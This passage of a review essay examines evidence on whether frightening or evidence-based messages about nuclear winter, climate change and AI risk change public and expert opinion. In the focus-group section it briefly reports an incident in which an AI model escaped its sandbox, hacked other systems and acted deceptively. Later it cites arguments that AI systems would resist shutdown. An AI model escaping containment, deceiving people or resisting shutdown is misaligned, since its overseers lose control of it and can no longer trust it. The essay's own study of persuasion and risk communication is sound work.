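Sagan (1983) presented the findings in *Nuclear Winter*, an article for *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. He gave a temperature of −25°C for the team's main scenario, told readers that the results horrified him, and wrote of "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species". He also explained the method and admitted that the real effects might be milder. By the earlier table's standards, the article was both frightening and evidence-driven. Powell mentions a box headed "Something you can do",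 which suggested writing to the American and Soviet leaders. The box gave readers an easy task but little reason to think it would work.

The article appeared on 30 October 1983, nearly eight weeks before the paper came out in *Science*. Sagan had hired a public relations firm, which promoted a conference in Washington and arranged a satellite link with Soviet scientists. According to Powell, Sagan publicized the findings early because he thought they were too important for the usual route and wanted to reach as many people as possible. Almost 100 scientists had reviewed the work at a private meeting that April, but outsiders had no published paper to check when the headlines appeared. Sagan himself wrote in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), his article for policymakers, that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than other claims.

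Critics attacked both the publicity and the physics. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) sceptically examined the promotion and the order of events. Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist, complained in *Nature* in 1986 that the field lacked scientific integrity. The original model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds or seasons. Also in 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported in *Foreign Affairs* that a three-dimensional model gave a much milder and shorter cooling, which people soon called "nuclear autumn". They considered the most apocalyptic conclusions extremely improbable but still expected serious harm to agriculture. Turco, Toon and colleagues replied in *Climate and Smoke* (1990) that the corrections had largely cancelled each other out.

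Scientists still disagree about how much soot burning cities would produce and how high it would rise. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to cause a nuclear winter. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues assumed that far more soot would reach it, and estimated that over five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. Severe cooling after a large war remains a credible danger, but the 1983 claim about extinction has much weaker support.

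Sagan's publicity made the idea famous, but the December poll showed no clear rise in public worry. The publicity also gave other scientists a reason to distrust the work, even if its calculations were right. Whether ordinary readers trusted scientists less is unknown, because the polls Powell collected covered only how likely people thought war was and how much they worried about it.

### The Doomsday Clock

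The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which published Sandman and Valenti's case against frightening people, also runs the Doomsday Clock, the best-known symbol of nuclear alarm. The clock has appeared in the magazine since 1947, and midnight stands for global catastrophe. A board of experts now sets the hands, usually once a year, after discussing nuclear weapons, climate change and new technologies. The magazine publishes the board's reasons, but the board doesn't use a formula to set the time.

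Critics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker object that the Clock is a publicity device that looks like a measurement. It stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, probably the closest the superpowers came to nuclear war. The magazine replies that the crisis ended before the editors could respond and that the Clock tracks longer trends. That is reasonable, but readers still cannot tell what probability a given time represents or what evidence would show it to be wrong. The Clock is best understood as expert opinion presented in a way meant to convey urgency.

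The Doomsday Clock moved from four minutes to midnight to three around the end of 1983, in the same months as the film *The Day After*, the nuclear winter publicity and the crisis over the Soviet downing of a Korean airliner, so any effect it had on the public can't be separated from theirs.

### Climate change and the language of emergency

In July 2017 *New York* magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth", by the journalist David Wallace-Wells. The article described the lethal heat, famine, ancient diseases released from melting ice, and perpetual war that climate change might cause by the end of the century if people failed to cut emissions. It quickly became the most-read article in the magazine's history, which fits the sharing result from the 63-country climate trial.

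The climate scientist Michael Mann, whom Wallace-Wells had interviewed, said that the article exaggerated the near-term danger from methane in thawing permafrost. He also said that it misread a correction to satellite data as a sign that the planet was warming twice as fast as scientists had thought, and the magazine amended that passage. In the *Washington Post*, Mann, Susan Joy Hassol and Tom Toles argued that doomsday scenarios are as harmful as denial because they make people feel that action is pointless.

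Wallace-Wells replied that the article described worst cases, as it said, and was not a forecast. He published an annotated version with a source for almost every claim, so that readers could check it. He also argued that far more people were complacent about the climate than paralysed by fear, and that scientists' caution had left the public unaware of what could happen.

The argument about accuracy could be settled line by line, and Mann won at least part of it. Neither man had good evidence of how the article affected its many readers, because nobody had randomly assigned people to read it and measured what they did next. The two men may also have had different readers in mind, since a worst case might motivate someone who is complacent but discourage someone who already despairs.

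In *Upping the Ante?* (2021), Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart gave Americans news stories that used the term "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The term made little difference to readers' emotions or their support for action, though "climate emergency" made the news slightly less credible in some comparisons. Danielle Goldwert and colleagues (2024) compared ten such terms among about 6,000 people in 63 countries and found no difference in willingness to act. Changing the label alone therefore seems to bring no benefit and may slightly reduce trust. These experiments don't measure the effects of hearing emergency language for years.

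The climate protests of 2018 and 2019 are the strongest case that alarm mobilises people. Greta Thunberg, who told leaders she wanted them to panic, began her school strike in August 2018, and by September 2019 organisers were counting millions of strikers worldwide. But her strike began after a summer of heatwaves and forest fires in Sweden. In October 2018 the United Nations climate panel published its report on limiting warming to 1.5°C, which newspapers widely turned into a twelve-year deadline. The strikers also had something simple to do on a fixed day, often with their friends. The alarming language may have been essential, but it coincided with several other things known to bring people out to protest. The later fall in turnout is also weak evidence that alarm wears people out, because the pandemic stopped mass gatherings in 2020.

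## Fearful and hopeful messages about AI

The nuclear and climate campaigns don't show how much fear contributed, but experimenters can isolate its effect by randomly choosing who reads a frightening text. A few researchers have tried this with warnings about AI, but only one compared fearful and hopeful articles about the same catastrophic risks. Most of the others compared a frightening text with a text on another subject, with no text, or with the same readers' earlier opinions.

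### Fear against hope

Johanna Roniger ran the most direct test, for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles described how quickly AI was advancing and how future systems might cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article dealt only with these risks. The hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. Readers then reported which emotions they had felt, how credible the article was, and what they thought about the risk and about several responses to it.

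The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. Participants rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). Readers of the fearful article were a third as likely as the control group to choose 1, and 9% of them chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group. But readers also found the fearful article less credible, and in Roniger's analysis this partly offset the effect of the fear.

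The fearful article also raised support the most for a proposed six-month pause in AI development. Readers who felt afraid were more likely to support the pause, and readers who felt hopeful were less likely to. The results were different for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support for the agency above the control group's level. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences among the three articles were small enough to be chance. Fear was still associated with more support for the agency. The hopeful article produced less fear, but it seems to have made up for this because its readers thought that regulation would work and found the article more credible.

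The best tone may therefore depend on what a campaigner is asking for. News of promising safety work could make regulation look feasible but a pause look unnecessary. Perceived efficacy plays a part, as Witte's model of threat and efficacy would predict.

The experiment provides stronger evidence that the articles worked than of why they worked. Roniger randomly assigned people to read different articles, but could not randomly assign fear or belief in regulation. People inclined to trust government may have both expected the agency to work and supported it, whichever article they read. Roniger also wrote only one article for each tone, so any other difference between the articles could have produced the results. For example, the hopeful article included information about safety efforts that the fearful one left out. Roniger also warned that the project had tested too many things without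 firm hypotheses.

Roniger's finding on credibility matters most to anyone worried about the harm that alarm might do, but few other studies address it. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) compared articles about AI's risks with articles about its progress in two German experiments, but they measured trust in the AI system. In the first experiment, with 862 people, readers of the optimistic article put more trust in a chatbot that answered patients' medical questions. A warning that makes people trust chatbots less may be doing what its writer intended. These results don't show whether readers also trust the writer less, and Roniger's single fearful article is thin evidence on that question.

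### Before and after a doomsday packet

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people think differently about AI when writers describe it in human terms. They found little or no difference. To check that one reading session could change opinions at all, they gave another 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. One passage compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons and warned that the clock was ticking, so the packet combined fear with urgency. The researchers analysed the answers of the 97 people who passed a reading test.

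They reported the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times as probable if opinions changed as if they stayed the same. After reading the packet, people had a more negative view of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of 147,324) and less confidence in safety testing (37). Their views seem to have changed little, if at all, on whether AI would replace human workers and how much users and developers are to blame for harm. The results were inconclusive for views on whether humans might lose control of AI. That is surprising for a packet about catastrophe, but 97 readers may have been too few to reveal a modest change.

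The drop in confidence in safety testing could be a problem for campaigners, because many of them call for such testing. One of the survey's questions was how far testing can prevent people from using an AI system to do harm. A text that frightens readers about AI may also persuade them that tests are useless, and Roniger's results suggest that people are less willing to support a measure they don't expect to work.

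However, both changes are weaker evidence than the large Bayes factors suggest, because a Bayes factor can support the claim that answers changed without identifying the cause. Someone who gives an opinion of AI, reads three alarming articles and then sees the same question again can easily guess what the researchers expect. Others may think harder the second time. A control group that answers both surveys without reading the alarming articles would show how much answers change anyway. Hou and colleagues had 718 participants in other groups who read neutral explanations of AI between the surveys, but they tested the Doomsday group's change against zero instead of comparing it with the changes in those groups.

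The result on safety testing has a further weakness. The surveys before and after the packet used different questions on this topic, and everyone answered them in the same order. If the later questions tended to get more sceptical answers, confidence would have appeared to fall even among people who hadn't read the packet. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, so that result is more trustworthy.

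In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of these risks, ran an early study with the same basic design. It showed news articles or videos about AI to 500 American and Dutch people in ten groups of 50. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles. The researchers also asked people to list the most likely causes of extinction. After seeing the material, an average of 40% moved AI up their list or added it, ranging from 26% to 64% across the groups.

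Without a control group, the 40% is hard to interpret, because it includes everyone who moved AI up without subtracting those who moved it down. Even if people had reordered their lists at random, some would have moved AI up. The rise in the average estimate doesn't have this flaw, since an average includes both rises and falls, but it could still reflect people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

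In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson compared four short texts about AI risk, each with 25 readers. Readers scored their change in concern from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned). A story about people gradually losing control of AI averaged 1.88. A text about the worries of experts averaged 1.52, an analogy about superintelligence 1.36, and an argument that AI systems interpret their goals literally 1.24. Vivid stories may well work better than arguments, but differences this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time if the four texts were equally effective. The story also took the longest to read, at about four minutes.

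Wilson reports that 79% of readers became more concerned, and concludes that people's views on AI risk are easy to influence. The survey made that answer likely, because readers had to judge for themselves whether the text had changed their minds, and the form offered three degrees of "more concerned" but only one option for "less". A fifth of the sample were Wilson's friends and family.

### The distraction hypothesis

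Some critics object to warnings about extinction mainly because they think the warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. This claim is called the distraction hypothesis. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who made a version of this argument in 2023 when they told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

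Talk of extinction could distract individuals or institutions from present harms. Someone who starts to worry about extinction might worry less about biased hiring software. A legislature might spend its limited time on hypothetical superintelligence and never address the software. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one form of the institutional argument, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. Both steps are open to question. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment need not mean less attention to present harms.

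Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks makes individuals less concerned about its present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all in the United States except for 1,500 Britons in the second. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about one subject: AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

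The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. A dash means the article gives no result for that study.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
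| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted the results for the number of tests. Both increases in the first row remained statistically significant, as did the +0.18 in the second. People who read about existential risk therefore thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, and they became no less worried about what it could already do.

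In Study 2, people who had just read about extinction rated present harms as less serious (−0.42), which is consistent with distraction. The difference narrowly missed significance after the adjustment and didn't reappear in the larger third study. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third study could have missed a fall of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. A large distraction effect on individuals now looks unlikely, at least straight after reading, but a small one remains possible.

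Participants thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than present harms, and that existential harm was less likely. But they expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened, which is surprising if they were picturing human extinction. Either the headlines and questions failed to convey what was at stake, or people don't use ten-point scales to show how much worse one harm is than another.

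The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. The cautious reading is better because the experiments only tested individuals who had read five headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

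Every headline in the experiments imitated the same sober newspaper. This made sense for comparing topics, but it means nobody yet knows whether a more lurid account of extinction would distract people more.

### Deadlines and a real incident

Warnings about AI often come with a date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey experiment that varied the date. Three groups each read a different year, 2026, 2030 or 2060, for the arrival of AI that could replace workers in a wide range of professions, and a fourth group read no date. All three dates made people more aware of the risk of automation, but only the group given 2060 became significantly more worried about losing jobs.

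If urgency always increased worry, the group given 2026 should have worried most. Perhaps a deadline less than three years away seemed too soon to be credible. The result doesn't prove that distant dates are more worrying, because an effect can reach significance in one group and narrowly miss it in another. Unemployment is also a much more familiar threat than extinction. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that campaigners can make people more worried just by moving the date closer.

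Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) also found that plausibility was the main obstacle in its focus groups. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions. In July 2026, the firm tested a script on liberal and conservative men and women. The script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

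Before the second round in August, full details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (a closed test environment), hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that people had dismissed as fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them, and the firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

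The account of the incident was both frightening and informative, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fear from that of evidence. Engagious had also rewritten other parts of the script, adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. It did not assign people to the two scripts at random and gives no figures for the size of the effect. The conservatives' reaction is a hint that an event can persuade people who distrust the usual witnesses, but a controlled experiment would have to confirm this.

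In the first round, participants supported the six policies in the script, such as government tests of AI systems and compulsory reporting of incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners who only want support for such policies may therefore gain little by frightening people about extinction.

### Whether the effects last

The studies by Roniger, by Hoes and Gilardi, and by Hou and colleagues measured opinions in the same session as the reading, so they didn't measure how long any effects lasted. The Existential Risk Observatory didn't measure this either, but cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

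That may be optimistic. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with people five to ten months after an AI system or a human had tried to change their minds in a written conversation. In two of the studies, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. An article or a set of headlines is probably less memorable than a conversation. But people who read a warning about AI will keep seeing news about AI, which could remind them of the warning or contradict it.

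Evidence about behaviour is just as scarce. People who read Roniger's fearful articles and people who read the hopeful ones were both more likely than the control group to say that they would look for more information and talk about the risks within six months. The effects were small, and the survey measured only intentions. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development among their measures, but the main text of their article covers only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. Trippenbach and colleagues came closer to studying recruitment by comparing how well 18 messages motivated people to act.

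## How people respond to explicit arguments and evidence

Readers in Roniger's study found the fearful article about AI less credible than the hopeful one, but there is only limited evidence that campaigners would do better to leave out the fear and simply explain why the danger is real. Short arguments barely change what the public thinks about AI risk, and people give credit for evidence they can't check. Experts can judge arguments more strictly, but the studies of experts are too small to show which arguments change their minds.

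### Ten arguments and a decoy

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four informal polls of the American public, with about 570 participants in total and 500 in the largest. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one short argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

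In the largest poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. Estimates were already fairly high, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Even this small rise is uncertain, because a gap as large as the one between 20% and 15% would turn up by chance about one time in fifteen if the arguments had no overall effect.

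AI Impacts also included a decoy. Like the others, it was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. The decoy was third worst at raising people's estimates of the risk, yet only two of the ten real arguments were rated more compelling. Many participants may have read carelessly, or taken "compelling" to mean something like "clearly written". One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to zero. A campaigner who asks people how good an argument is will therefore learn little about whether it changed their minds.

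In the first poll, each argument for AI risk was followed by a list of counterarguments. Of the 40 people who responded, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. That split between lowering and raising is unlikely to be chance, even in such a small sample. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later polls, estimates rose overall. These were separate polls, not randomly assigned groups, so something else may also have changed.

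This is awkward for anyone who wants to persuade by explicit argument, since the main objections help an audience check the premises. Including them may lose a campaigner some believers, but leaving them out gives opponents an easy reply. If the counterarguments were sound, though, the people who lowered their estimates were responding as they should. The counterarguments also came last, and one reader of the results suggested following each with a response, which AI Impacts had not tried.

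The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, although campaigners use it constantly. The same reader pointed out that the text said experts gave "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction, and that more than half of the participants had probably started with a higher number. Someone who believes the risk is 11% and learns that experts say 5% has a reason to lower their estimate. The poor result may therefore be due to the number rather than distrust of experts.

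The most successful arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people using AI to build catastrophic tools or change happening too fast. Arguments that described AI as a rival species or a new kind of agent ranked lower. Only about 45 people read each argument, however, so the ranking could easily change in another poll.

### An evening at Harvard

A longer and livelier presentation seems to have moved people more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 by Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

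Kestin and Soares matched the anonymous answers of 89 people who took a survey before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table groups the changes by how much people said they already knew about the arguments, leaving out one person who had heard nothing.

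| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among experts comes from two people. It can't show that knowing more about AI makes someone resistant to the argument.

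Newcomers to the arguments shifted more than people who already knew them. Those who knew the arguments did not start with higher estimates, which counts against the explanation that they had already taken them into account. The timing of the survey may have exaggerated the difference, because attendees reported their prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just changed their mind may have felt that the material was new and ticked "a little", while someone who was unmoved may have felt that they had heard it all before. Asking about familiarity before the event would have avoided this problem.

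The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and they began with a median estimate of about 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The results describe only half of the roughly 180 people who attended. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if people who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second, the true effect was smaller.

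Soares, the speaker, and Kestin, the moderator, also wrote the study, so both had reasons to want the evening to go well. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is a reason for people with no stake in the result to repeat the study, preferably with a control group. They acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report higher estimates just after hearing the speaker argue for them.

Counterarguments did not have the effect at Harvard that they had in the AI Impacts poll. This may be because Soares could answer them, but that is only a guess, since the studies differ in many other ways. An experimenter could easily test it by giving some people an argument, others the argument with objections, and others the argument with objections and replies.

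### Showing how scientists know

Kim comes closer to a fair test of evidence by varying the kind of evidence while keeping the claim the same. Kim randomly assigned 1,435 Americans to read either one of four articles about climate change or an unrelated article about a Nobel Prize. All four climate articles began and ended the same way and predicted that rising seas could flood parts of Miami Beach almost daily by the end of the century.

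Two of the articles relied on demonstrative evidence. They explained that seawater expands as it warms and that melting ice adds water to the sea. They also described the tide gauges, satellites and floats that scientists use to measure the change, and how computer models turn the measurements into forecasts. The other two articles relied on testimonial evidence. They named the scientific institutions that support the forecast, explained why the United Nations climate panel is an authority, and quoted scientists on how strongly experts agree. For each kind of evidence, one article named ChatGPT as its author and the other named a human climate scientist, but the named author did not significantly change the advantage of one kind of evidence over the other.

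Readers then rated their agreement with the claims about Miami Beach on a seven-point scale. On average, agreement was 0.81 points higher among readers of the climate articles than among readers of the unrelated one. It was 0.20 points, or about 0.13 standard deviations, higher with demonstrative evidence than with testimonial evidence. Citing authorities raised agreement too, and explaining the method raised it only modestly more.

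Neither kind of evidence increased support for climate policies such as carbon taxes. Kim suggests that this was partly because the articles never explained how the policies would prevent flooding. Witte's model would also predict this, since readers learned that the danger was real but not that the policies would work. Someone who wants support for AI safety tests will probably need separate evidence that the tests would help.

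Average credibility ratings were close for articles with demonstrative evidence (5.27) and testimonial evidence (5.15), and the difference could easily be chance. Kim had expected demonstrative evidence to work partly by making the articles more credible. Readers of demonstrative evidence felt less strongly that the article was trying to manipulate them or decide for them, which is the feeling that leads to reactance. This difference was clearer, at 0.32 points, and people who had less of this feeling accepted the claims more. Kim concludes that explaining the method persuades mainly by letting readers reach the conclusion for themselves.

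This explanation is plausible, but the data support it less strongly than Kim suggests. In Kim's analysis, the reduction in felt pressure accounts for 0.06 of the 0.20 points. The estimate for credibility is slightly larger, at 0.07, but too imprecise to rule out zero. Credibility may matter just as much. Kim also measured felt pressure after people read the article, and some of them may have called it manipulative because they disagreed with it.

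Tone may also have affected how readers responded. The scientists in the testimonial articles called the science "unequivocal" and the conclusions "indisputable". Readers may have objected to being told there was nothing to discuss, and might have reacted better to an expert who admitted some doubt. An experiment comparing confident and cautious scientists could separate the effect of testimony from the effect of a domineering tone.

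The advantage of demonstrative evidence was largest among people with little trust in scientists (0.31 points), and it disappeared among people with a lot of trust. That makes sense, because people who distrust experts have little reason to take their word. The result also fits Engagious' focus groups, in which conservatives were unimpressed by the warnings of AI executives but many participants took an account of a real incident seriously. However, Kim describes an earlier experiment by Kim and Liu (2024) in which people with no trust in climate scientists responded better to a statement of scientific consensus than to an explanation of why humans are causing climate change. That explanation did not cover how scientists collect and analyse data, which may account for the difference. Still, Kim's result is not a safe basis for a campaign aimed at sceptics until someone replicates it.

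### When more facts mean less accuracy

Before the main experiment, Kim tested earlier drafts of the articles on 310 people. One draft was mostly about how many experts and institutions agreed with the forecast, while another explained how scientists collect and analyse data. Separate groups of readers gave the two drafts about the same rating for explaining scientists' methods (5.00 out of 7 for the first and 5.13 for the second). Kim suspects that people reading the first draft quickly saw a lot of scientists' names and assumed that it covered their methods too. Readers noticed the difference only after Kim rewrote the articles to make it more obvious.

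*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger project that shows what can happen when a persuader exploits this tendency, deliberately or not. In it, 19 AI models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues. The 76,977 participants, all British adults, rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with an AI model for about nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again.

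The researchers randomly varied the AI's instructions. In the basic version, they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. In others, they told it to use a particular strategy, such as telling stories, reframing the issue in terms of moral values, or concentrating on facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic version. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens to people and draws out their own experiences, both did worse than the basic version.

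Conversations seem to have been persuasive largely because they contained many checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not directly randomize the number of claims, so this figure can't prove that the claims caused the change. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides further evidence by showing that the AI became only about as persuasive as the human experts when its output was limited. Human persuaders who made more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive.

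These results support the view that the public responds to information, but the most persuasive conversations also contained more errors. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI system with web search check 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings were similar to those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the model was instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would make about 22 claims in a conversation, and that 30% of them would be inaccurate.

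The errors themselves don't seem to have made the AI more persuasive. For a given total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate claims showed no sign of persuading people better. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction increased the proportion of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The AI may have run out of accurate facts and continued with inaccurate ones, but people still changed their minds.

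Even checkable claims can be testimony, because someone who hears twenty of them in nine minutes has to take the speaker's word for most. Demonstrative evidence can also mislead people who cannot inspect it themselves. Readers of Kim's articles, for example, could not inspect the tide gauges and trusted that the description of the method was accurate.

The same thing could happen to a campaign about AI risk that tests many messages and keeps the ones that change the most minds. Such a test rewards messages full of factual claims and doesn't penalise false ones, so the campaign would need to check the facts before testing the messages. People may not be more careful with a claim as strange as human extinction than with the ordinary political issues in these experiments. AI Impacts' participants, who were reading about extinction, rated an argument about music as more compelling than most of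 the real arguments.

Most warnings also lack the advantage of being a conversation. Written messages of about 200 words from two of the same models moved opinions by 6.1 and 6.9 points, clearly less than conversations with those models did. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained one month later. These results suggest that a campaigner should expect less from a leaflet than from a discussion, and less still after a few weeks.

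### What AI researchers find convincing

Explicit arguments should be most likely to persuade people who build AI systems, because they can check technical claims that the public has to take on trust. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. Gates asked them about two arguments for AI risk: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them down.

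The researchers were divided on both arguments. Some sceptics said developers would test systems and fix problems before releasing them. Others said nobody would design a system with goals that gave it such incentives, or that people would supervise it closely enough to intervene. Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would like to work on the problem. Some who were not interested said they would need to see examples of it in existing systems. The incident that horrified Engagious' focus groups in 2026 is the kind of example they asked for.

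Five or six months later, 51% of those who answered a follow-up question said that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said that it led them to do something new in their work. That is impressive for a single conversation, but the researchers were reporting on themselves to their interviewer, and a lasting effect could mean that they had become more sceptical. The interviews also took place before the release of ChatGPT, and a researcher asked today would have much more progress to consider. At the time, 22% of the researchers thought that humanity would never develop advanced general AI, most often because they couldn't see it coming from the progress so far.

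*Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, a companion analysis of the interviews, reports that researchers who rejected the arguments had lower h-indices on average. The h-index is a rough measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work. The finding is evidence against the idea that the arguments appeal mainly to less accomplished researchers, though it doesn't show that the arguments are right.

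Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, asked 28 machine-learning (ML) researchers to rate a selection of introductions to AI risk. The researchers preferred technical pieces by other ML researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fears, and they wanted empirical evidence. Joe Carlsmith's step-by-step argument that AI poses an existential risk, one of the most explicit written, came last.

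The survey gives only limited support to the idea that experts want calm evidence and that campaigners should provide it. Respondents rated how much they liked each text, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was, but they were not asked whether it had changed their minds. The most popular choice was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt that discusses AI risk only in part of its final post. Several readers of the results pointed out that it is easy to agree with a text that says little about the disputed claim. The researchers may also have been responding to the authors' standing in their field, which someone could test by putting different names on the same text.

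Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, improved on this by assigning the texts at random and measuring opinions before and after reading. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 took part. At the start, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, but 43% thought that warnings about such risks were generally overstated. The 87 people who reached the final part had each read one of four texts: Russell's excerpt, Joy's essay, Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario or the neutral magazine article.

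After reading, people were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was not statistically significant. Responses to the four texts, including the magazine article, did not differ significantly either.

Each text had only about 22 readers, so the comparison could easily have missed a useful difference between Russell's text and Aschenbrenner's. With two groups of that size, a comparison is more likely than not to miss any difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, which is three times the typical gap that O'Keefe and Hoeken found between two ways of writing a message. The result therefore does not show that a vivid scenario and a careful argument work equally well on experts.

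Field found that readers considered Russell's text the most plausible and convincing. Some written comments were scathing about other approaches. One person wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph. These reactions agree with the earlier ratings by Gates and Burns' researchers. Experts may therefore respect a speaker less for presenting a frightening scenario, even if nobody has shown that a sober argument persuades them.

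Field suggests that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the ideas behind the warnings. Of those surveyed, 63% had little or no familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. People who knew such ideas also tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning methods of supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

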